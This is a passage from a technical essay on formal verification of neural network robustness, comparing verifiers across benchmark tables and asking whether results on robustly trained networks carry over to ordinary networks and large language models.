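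One of them relies on pairs of neurons that cannot both output zero. Their inputs are s + b and −s + c, with b + c > 0, so at least one input is always positive. The network takes the larger output from each pair, and the smallest of these is the right label's score. All other labels score zero, so the right label always scores highest. Suppose s lies between −1 and 1, and b = c = 0.5. Both neurons are unstable, because their inputs range from −0.5 to 1.5, but the larger output is 0.5 + |s|, which is at least 0.5. A verifier that bounds the neurons separately allows both outputs to be zero at once, so it finds no positive margin. With more pairs, it has more of these impossible cases to rule out.

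Another construction begins with small ReLU functions that map the whole input box to a single point, followed by a network of any size. In one dimension, the function is

t + max(α − x, 0) + max(x − β, 0),

which equals t whenever x lies between α and β. If the box lies inside that range, both neurons are provably off, and everything after them is constant. Four verifiers solved all five instances of this type in an average of four to six seconds each. Deep convolutional networks whose layers shrink every perturbation were also easy, and all five verifiers solved all 50 instances.

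The table compares some of these constructions with two older benchmarks. All verifiers ran on ordinary processors, with a time limit of 600 seconds for the constructed instances and 360 seconds for the older benchmarks. A dash means the verifier could not handle the network's structure.

| Instances | α,β-CROWN | Marabou | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that cannot both be off | 13/14 | 2/14 | 6/14 | 14/14 | – |
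| Box reduced to one point | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | – |
| Shrinking convolutional layers | 50/50 | 50/50 | 50/50 | 50/50 | 50/50 |
| Softmax attention | 17/17 | – | 17/17 | 17/17 | – |
| MNIST, fully connected | 41/90 | 38/90 | 35/90 | 47/90 | 37/90 |
| OVAL21 | 15/30 | 20/30 | 18/30 | 8/30 | 3/30 |

The ranking of verifiers depends heavily on the kind of problem, and a single overall score hides this. PyRAT solved all 14 instances with paired neurons but only eight of 30 in OVAL21. Marabou solved two of the 14 but had the best result on OVAL21.

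Troxell and colleagues also made instances that are certain to have counterexamples by setting the radius slightly beyond a network's exact limit. These instances exposed a bug in how one popular verifier handled properties with several alternatives. The bug, which the verifier's developers have since fixed, had led it to report false proofs.

To explain timeouts, the framework estimates five properties of each instance: the smallest margin found by sampling, the looseness of the IBP bound, the share of unstable neurons, the number of different linear pieces encountered, and the effective number of input directions that affect the margin. For a gradient g, the last of these is approximately

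‖g‖₁² / ‖g‖₂²,

averaged over sampled inputs. If only one of three inputs matters, as with g = (3, 0, 0), the result is 9/9 = 1. If all three matter equally, as with g = (1, 1, 1), it is 9/3 = 3.

In the combined results, the share of unstable neurons had little effect on the timeout rate when this effective dimension was small. This supports the explanation of why control networks can be easy to verify without robust training, although Troxell and colleagues did not test ACAS Xu or the other control benchmarks. Seven OVAL21 instances that could each be proved by at most two verifiers had effective dimensions above 1,000, more than twice the highest value in the MNIST set. The last 16 instances in the MNIST set instead had extremely loose IBP bounds.

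Most of these constructions build robustness into the network by formula, so they cannot replace a benchmark of ordinary trained networks. But the exact-radius method can produce instances with known answers from any ReLU network small enough for a mixed-integer solver, including a naturally trained one.

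## Whether results on easily verified networks carry over to ordinary ones

Benchmark results can support three expectations about ordinary networks, meaning networks trained for accuracy with no plan to verify them. A verifier might solve a similar percentage of problems on them, it might outperform the same verifiers, or the techniques that made it fast might work on them too. Any one of these expectations can be wrong while the others are right. For example, a verifier that solves 90 per cent of benchmark problems and 10 per cent of problems on ordinary networks may still be the best choice for both.

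### Solved percentages

A verifier's high percentage score on image benchmarks is weak evidence about ordinary networks if three things are true: many of these benchmarks use robustly trained networks, those networks have fewer unstable neurons than ordinary ones, and solve time depends on the number of unstable neurons.

The premise about benchmarks fits the competition, as far as proposers have stated their training methods, but it fits the wider literature less well. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, gathered 79 image classifiers from public repositories that verification researchers use. König lists natural training for 38 of them, adversarial training for 26 and some form of certified training for 15.

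The other two premises are true only with qualifications. Bound training reduces instability mainly at the radius used in training, and the network trained on semidefinite bounds had more unstable neurons than stable ones. Solve time also depends on more than the number of unstable neurons. Xiao and colleagues' MNIST networks had about 100 unstable neurons each, but their solve times differed almost sixfold.

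The conclusion doesn't depend on counting neurons, because training methods can be compared directly. In 2019, Salman, Yang and colleagues made this comparison on MNIST in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, using small fully connected networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. They ran the exact verifier of Tjeng and colleagues with a limit of one hour per image. On naturally trained networks, the verifier left 28 per cent of the test images undecided at ε = 0.03 and 41 per cent at ε = 0.05. On bound-trained networks, it decided every image, even at ε = 0.4.

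A common reply is that benchmark proposers remove the easy instances, so the remaining ones are hard whatever the training method. Salman and colleagues' error rates can be used to test this. They also report how many images an attack breaks and how many a fast incomplete bound proves robust. A filter like the one for the competition's vision transformers would remove both groups. The table shows how many images would remain and the share of those that the exact verifier decides. The last two columns are calculated on the assumption that the exact verifier also decides every removed image. All figures are percentages.

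| Training and test radius | Attack succeeds | Fast bound proves | Left after filter | Of these, decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, 0.02 | 10.06 | 64.89 | 25.05 | 87 |
| Natural, 0.03 | 20.37 | 24.15 | 55.48 | 49 |
| Adversarial, 0.03 | 4.17 | 86.60 | 9.23 | 83 |
| Natural, 0.05 | 53.37 | 0.61 | 46.02 | 12 |
| Adversarial, 0.05 | 6.06 | 66.91 | 27.03 | 81 |
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 15.86 | 28.66 | 55.48 | 67 |
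| Bound, 0.1 | 13.39 | 81.68 | 4.93 | 100 |

The networks still differ in difficulty after filtering. At ε = 0.05, the verifier decides 81 per cent of the remaining images for the adversarially trained network and 12 per cent for the natural one. At ε = 0.1, it decides all the remaining images for the bound-trained network and two-thirds for the adversarially trained one. At each shared radius, the more robustly trained network has fewer images left after filtering, and those images are also easier to decide.

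The networks are tiny, there is only one per training method and radius, and newer verifiers have overtaken the one used. The fast bound is also the one that bound training optimised. At a shared radius, the natural network's images probably lie closer to their nearest counterexamples, which makes them harder to verify for reasons other than the network's internal structure. But anyone predicting the percentage solved at a given radius faces both sources of difficulty together, so the prediction fails whichever is responsible.

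Benchmark results can also underestimate how often a verifier succeeds on ordinary networks. At ε = 0.02, the verifier decided about 97 per cent of all images for the natural network, far more than α,β-CROWN decided on the deliberately difficult selection in the Challenging Certified Training benchmark. A benchmark percentage is therefore not a reliable upper limit for ordinary networks unless the radius and the selection of instances are comparable.

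### Rankings of verifiers

A ranking could stay the same even if all the percentages fell. König's study is the broadest test of whether it does, although it was not designed around training methods. It covers 41 MNIST networks and 38 CIFAR-10 networks, with 100 images for each, and eight exact verifiers, five of which run on CPUs and three on GPUs. The experiments took about 16 CPU-years and one GPU-year.

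The table gives results for ReLU networks without pooling layers at ε = 0.012 (about 3/255), with 2,500 problems per dataset. CPU verifiers had an hour per problem. In this comparison, König cut the GPU limit to about 77 seconds so that a GPU attempt would cost the same as a CPU attempt on a commercial cloud service.

| Verifier | MNIST solved | MNIST proved | CIFAR-10 solved | CIFAR-10 proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
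| β-CROWN (GPU) | 2,245 | 2,143 | 1,819 | 61 |
| MN-BaB (GPU) | 2,083 | 2,025 | 1,622 | 16 |
| BaDNB (GPU) | 1,171 | 1,072 | 2,217 | 86 |
| VeriNet (CPU) | 1,799 | 1,675 | 841 | 20 |
| nnenum (CPU) | 1,754 | 1,686 | 76 | 26 |
| Marabou (CPU) | 1,001 | 995 | 400 | 6 |
| Neurify (CPU) | 871 | 748 | 915 | 20 |
| BaBSB (CPU) | 358 | 161 | 307 | 0 |

The best verifier changes from β-CROWN on MNIST to BaDNB on CIFAR-10. Among the CPU verifiers, it changes from VeriNet to Neurify, and nnenum drops from a close second to last. The ranking also depends on whether one counts all solved problems or only proofs of robustness. Nearly all the solved CIFAR-10 problems have counterexamples, so the totals mostly measure how well each verifier finds them. MN-BaB solved 21 times as many CIFAR-10 problems as nnenum but proved robustness in fewer cases.

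The mix of training methods changes along with the dataset. Of the 25 MNIST networks behind the table, 16 had natural training and four had certified training. Of the 25 CIFAR-10 networks, nine had natural training and 11 had certified training. König identifies the method for six of these only by a reference, but their file names suggest the linear-program bounds of Eric Wong and Zico Kolter. The architectures and images also changed, and König never splits the results by training method, so training may not explain why the verifiers' ranking changed.

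Software errors also account for much of the reshuffling. On CIFAR-10, every CPU verifier stopped with an unsupported-structure or undefined error on at least 1,400 of the 2,500 problems. Four of them failed this way on exactly 1,400, which suggests that they could not process 14 of the 25 networks. Similar errors explain BaDNB's poor result on MNIST. König ran the CPU verifiers through a common interface with default settings, because that is how an outsider would probably use them. A network that a verifier can't read is a real failure for such a user, but it isn't evidence about whether the verifier's search suits ordinary networks.

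The relative performance of verifiers also depends on the perturbation radius. On MNIST, Marabou solved far fewer problems than most other verifiers at small radii but was competitive or better at the largest ones, up to 0.04. A verifier chosen from results at one radius could therefore be the wrong choice at another, even for the same networks.

König's results also differ from those of the 2022 competition, which is another reason for caution. β-CROWN dominated the other GPU verifiers in every category of the competition, but in König's collection each of the leading GPU verifiers solved problems that the others could not. König attributes this mainly to the larger and more varied collection, since the competition had only 17 networks for local robustness. Tuning is another plausible explanation, because competition teams see the benchmarks beforehand and, as Ladner and colleagues note,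 supply the parameters for their own tools.

In the tests by Troxell and colleagues, the fully connected MNIST benchmark appears to consist of networks that König lists as naturally trained, while OVAL21 appears to use networks trained on bounds. PyRAT came first on the MNIST set but fourth on OVAL21, where Marabou came first. The difference in training could explain the change in ranking, but the two benchmarks also differ in dataset, architecture and how their developers chose the instances.

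König's data may already contain a better test. It includes three MNIST networks called convSmall, one trained naturally, one adversarially and one with DiffAI, a certified training method. If the shared name means a shared architecture, comparing the existing results across these three would show whether training alone changes the verifiers' ranking. The data also includes similar groups with only natural and adversarial training. Until someone publishes such a comparison, the evidence shows that rankings are unstable in general, but not that training is the cause.

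### Techniques

A technique can be correct for every ReLU network and still save much more time on some than on others. Salman and colleagues measured this for relaxations that replace each ReLU separately with a convex set, a large class that includes IBP, CROWN and the linear-program dual used in bound training. For ReLUs, the tightest of these relaxations is the triangle. They also prove that methods based on the dual problem cannot give tighter bounds than the triangle, so it limits how tight any method in the class can be.

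Finding that limit takes a great deal of computation, because the triangles depend on the limits l and u of every neuron. Salman and colleagues computed these limits layer by layer, solving two linear programs for each neuron, and then solved another program for each wrong label. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 machines and took more than 22 CPU-years. Ordinary verifiers approximate these bounds instead.

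The table shows the share of MNIST images proved robust on the networks with two hidden layers. The last column is the share the attack fails to break, so the true share of robust images lies between the values in the last two columns.

| Training and radius | Fast bound | Best triangle bound | Exact, one hour | Attack fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, 0.03 | 24.15 | 34.30 | 51.33 | 79.63 |
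| Natural, 0.05 | 0.61 | 2.05 | 5.96 | 46.63 |
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 28.66 | 38.41 | 65.63 | 84.14 |
| Bound, 0.1 | 81.68 | 82.76 | 85.55 | 86.61 |
| Bound, 0.3 | 33.15 | 39.83 | 40.15 | 42.71 |

For the natural network at ε = 0.03 and the adversarially trained one at 0.1, the best relaxation closes only 18 per cent of the gap between the fast bound and the attack. Salman and colleagues conclude that further work on relaxations of this kind faces a barrier. They also searched for the largest provable radius on ten images per dataset and found a similar pattern. On MNIST, the radius at which the attack succeeded was 1.5 to 5 times the provable radius after natural or adversarial training, and less than 1.5 times after bound training. On CIFAR-10, it was 1.5 to 2 times the provable radius for all training methods.

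The barrier matters much less for the bound-trained networks. At ε = 0.3, the best relaxation closes 70 per cent of the gap and comes within a third of a percentage point of the exact answer. At ε = 0.1, it closes only 22 per cent, but the gap there is already small. The claim that better relaxations barely help is therefore accurate for ordinary networks but too strong for bound-trained ones at large radii.

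The table also shows that a technique can be more useful on ordinary networks than on the benchmark. Compared with the best relaxation, exact search proves another 27 per cent of the images for the adversarially trained network and 17 per cent for the natural network at 0.03. For the bound-trained network at 0.1, it adds less than 3 per cent, so a researcher who tested only on that network might reasonably have decided that branching was not worth the effort. The greater benefit on ordinary networks depends on the search finishing.

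Later verifiers go beyond the barrier by branching and by adding constraints that link several neurons. Ladner and colleagues list two such methods in α,β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS, both of which use cutting planes. A cutting plane is a constraint that removes part of a relaxation without removing any possible counterexample. Suppose the search has shown that no counterexample exists where neurons 1 and 2 are both on. With a₁ and a₂ as their on-off variables, the verifier can add

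a₁ + a₂ ≤ 1.

The relaxation may previously have allowed a₁ = a₂ = 0.8, which no triangle for a single neuron could exclude. The new constraint rules out this combination in every remaining part of the search. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) describe BICCOS as deriving such constraints from implications in the search tree, which tightens the initial bounds and reduces the depth of branching.

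In the 2026 competition, simple bounds failed to prove any of the CIFAR-100 or vision-transformer instances, while α,β-CROWN proved more than 60 per cent of each set. But the CIFAR-100 networks were apparently trained using bounds, and the transformers were trained adversarially. In Troxell and colleagues' tests, α,β-CROWN solved less than half of the problems on the MNIST networks that König lists as naturally trained. All these results are for the whole verifier, so they don't show how much the cutting planes contributed or whether they help on ordinary networks as much as on robust ones.

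Other techniques depend on tight interval bounds and may carry over badly to ordinary networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split CROWN's computation over two graphics processors, which cut the peak memory for one very wide network from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. To avoid constant communication between the processors, their version uses IBP for some intermediate bounds. On the competition's MNIST networks at ε = 0.02, this made no practical difference to the output bounds of the shallowest network. The bounds were looser by up to about 6 on the next deeper network and by almost 800 on the deepest, which left them valid but useless.

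König lists networks with these names as naturally trained. The same shortcut should lose much less precision on an IBP-trained network, where interval bounds are close to exact. Vorobyov and Ilyushin did not run that comparison, but a developer who tested the method only on IBP-trained networks could easily overlook the loss. Their other method splits only the storage of the weights across processors, and its bounds are identical to the original ones on any network.

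### Training a network so that it can be verified

Some researchers would question whether verifiers need to handle ordinary networks, since they think training and verification should be designed together and anyone who needs a guarantee should train the network for it. Salman and colleagues concede this point in their conclusion. If verification is meant to help produce networks with low certified error, a barrier for ordinary networks need not matter, because training may produce networks on which the relaxation is accurate. They cite IBP as an example, since its bounds are often loose but training with it gave some of the best certified results of the time.

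The strongest argument for this position is that an ordinary network often has little robustness to prove. In Croce and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, attacks or the verifier showed that the natural network was not robust on 91 per cent of images, so even a perfect verifier could have proved robustness on at most 9 per cent. A faster search would mostly have confirmed that the network was unsafe, which its owner could have learned from an attack.

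But this depends on the radius. On the small natural MNIST network at ε = 0.03, the attack failed on almost 80 per cent of the images, but the exact verifier proved only 51 per cent robust. The owner would not know whether the network was robust on more than a quarter of the test set, even after an hour of computation per image. A better verifier would make a practical difference at such radii.

The most familiar objection to training for verification is that it lowers accuracy. Salman and colleagues' networks with two hidden layers misclassified 2.05 per cent of unchanged MNIST images after natural training. After bound training, the error was 4.09 per cent for a radius of ε = 0.1, 15.72 per cent for 0.2 and 39.22 per cent for 0.3. At ε = 0.3, the guarantee covers a classifier that few people would want to use, though a larger architecture would do better.

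On CIFAR-10, naturally trained classifiers have exceeded 95 per cent accuracy for years. Kaulen's recent certifiably trained networks reach 83.5 and 85.4 per cent for a radius of 2/255, and about 57 per cent for 8/255. Even the 85.4 per cent network makes about three times as many mistakes on unchanged images as a naturally trained one with 95 per cent accuracy. Part of this difference comes from architecture, because the most accurate natural classifiers are larger and designed differently. When Croce and colleagues compared training methods on a single architecture, bound training raised the error by about 14 points at 2/255, but they used an older method, and the increase is probably smaller with current ones.

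Whether the loss of accuracy is acceptable depends on how much harm a mistake does and what happens when the network gives no certified answer. If a system can hand uncertified inputs to a person or a simpler controller, a less accurate network with proofs may be preferable. If the system must classify every photograph as accurately as possible and nobody relies on the proofs, natural training is the obvious choice.

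Retraining a network already in use requires its weights, suitable data and permission to change a model that people may have tested and approved. An outside auditor may have none of these. Fine-tuning naturally trained networks for consistent neurons, as Liu and colleagues did, is a partial solution, but it produces a new network, and the proof applies only to that network.

Training for robustness around individual images also does not prepare a network for every property. An owner may want to prove that a higher income never lowers a credit score, which means comparing two runs of the same network across a wide range of inputs. Bound training on small boxes does not specifically encourage neurons to stay stable over such a large set. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, the competition's standard language for writing properties, could not express properties involving several applications of one network,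 but Ladner and colleagues report that version 2.0, released in 2026, can.

Developers can sometimes design a training method for another property, as the developers of the competition's drone controller did, but they need to know the property before training and have a usable bound for it. This is realistic for a controller with six inputs and a fixed safety requirement, but much harder for a general-purpose model whose users discover what they want to check after its release.

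### Large ordinary models in 2026

For large models, memory can run out before the number of branches becomes a problem. In an example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin, the weights of one hidden layer with 262,144 neurons and 4,096 inputs take about 4 gigabytes. CROWN also needs matrices of coefficients, and branch and bound needs adjustable parameters for every neuron. In their experiments with the full search, these parameters took more memory than the weights, so dividing the weights among processors solved only part of the memory problem.

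They obtained a complete proof for the larger CIFAR-100 residual network from the 2024 competition, with its weights divided between two processors. This is an advance in scale, but the benchmark's proposers had apparently trained the network on bounds. VGG16 is not reported to have had robust training, but some of its properties change only one pixel. Neither result shows that an exact verifier can handle a large ordinary network when every pixel may vary by a useful amount.

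Large language models add a mathematical obstacle because their architecture, the transformer, usually contains softmax, a smooth function that turns scores into weights. Unlike a ReLU, softmax does not become linear after any finite number of splits. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) notes that an existing exact result for transformers applies to sparsemax, a different function, and that set-based methods that can give complete answers have not yet been demonstrated at the scale of ordinary softmax attention.

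Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation*, call formal verification computationally infeasible for modern language models because its running time is exponential and it needs access to the weights. Research from 2026 has extended incomplete methods to language models but has not removed these limits. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), for example, uses CORA to enclose a model's possible outputs in zonotopes, sets described by a centre and a list of directions. A bad output inside the enclosure may be one that the model can never produce, so the method can fail to determine whether the model can produce a bad output.

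*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related construction to GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The aim is to verify that the model's predicted next token, a word or part of a word, stays the same under small changes to its numerical input. GPT-2 chooses among 50,257 tokens, and the paper describes computing the required derivatives for all of them as intractable, so it builds the enclosure for a limited number of candidates. The experiment covers 50 samples at each radius. GPT-2 was not trained for verification, so this is a step towards ordinary models, but the method is again incomplete.

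For the largest models, researchers mostly seek other kinds of guarantees. *Vertex-Softmax* lists methods that certify a filter around the model, give statistical guarantees over a distribution of prompts, or check actions while the system runs. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) bounds the probability of rare harmful outputs. Such a bound can be more useful to an operator than a proof about a tiny box around one input, but it allows failures that an exact proof would exclude. Improving these bounds does not depend on how many ReLUs a verifier can prove stable.
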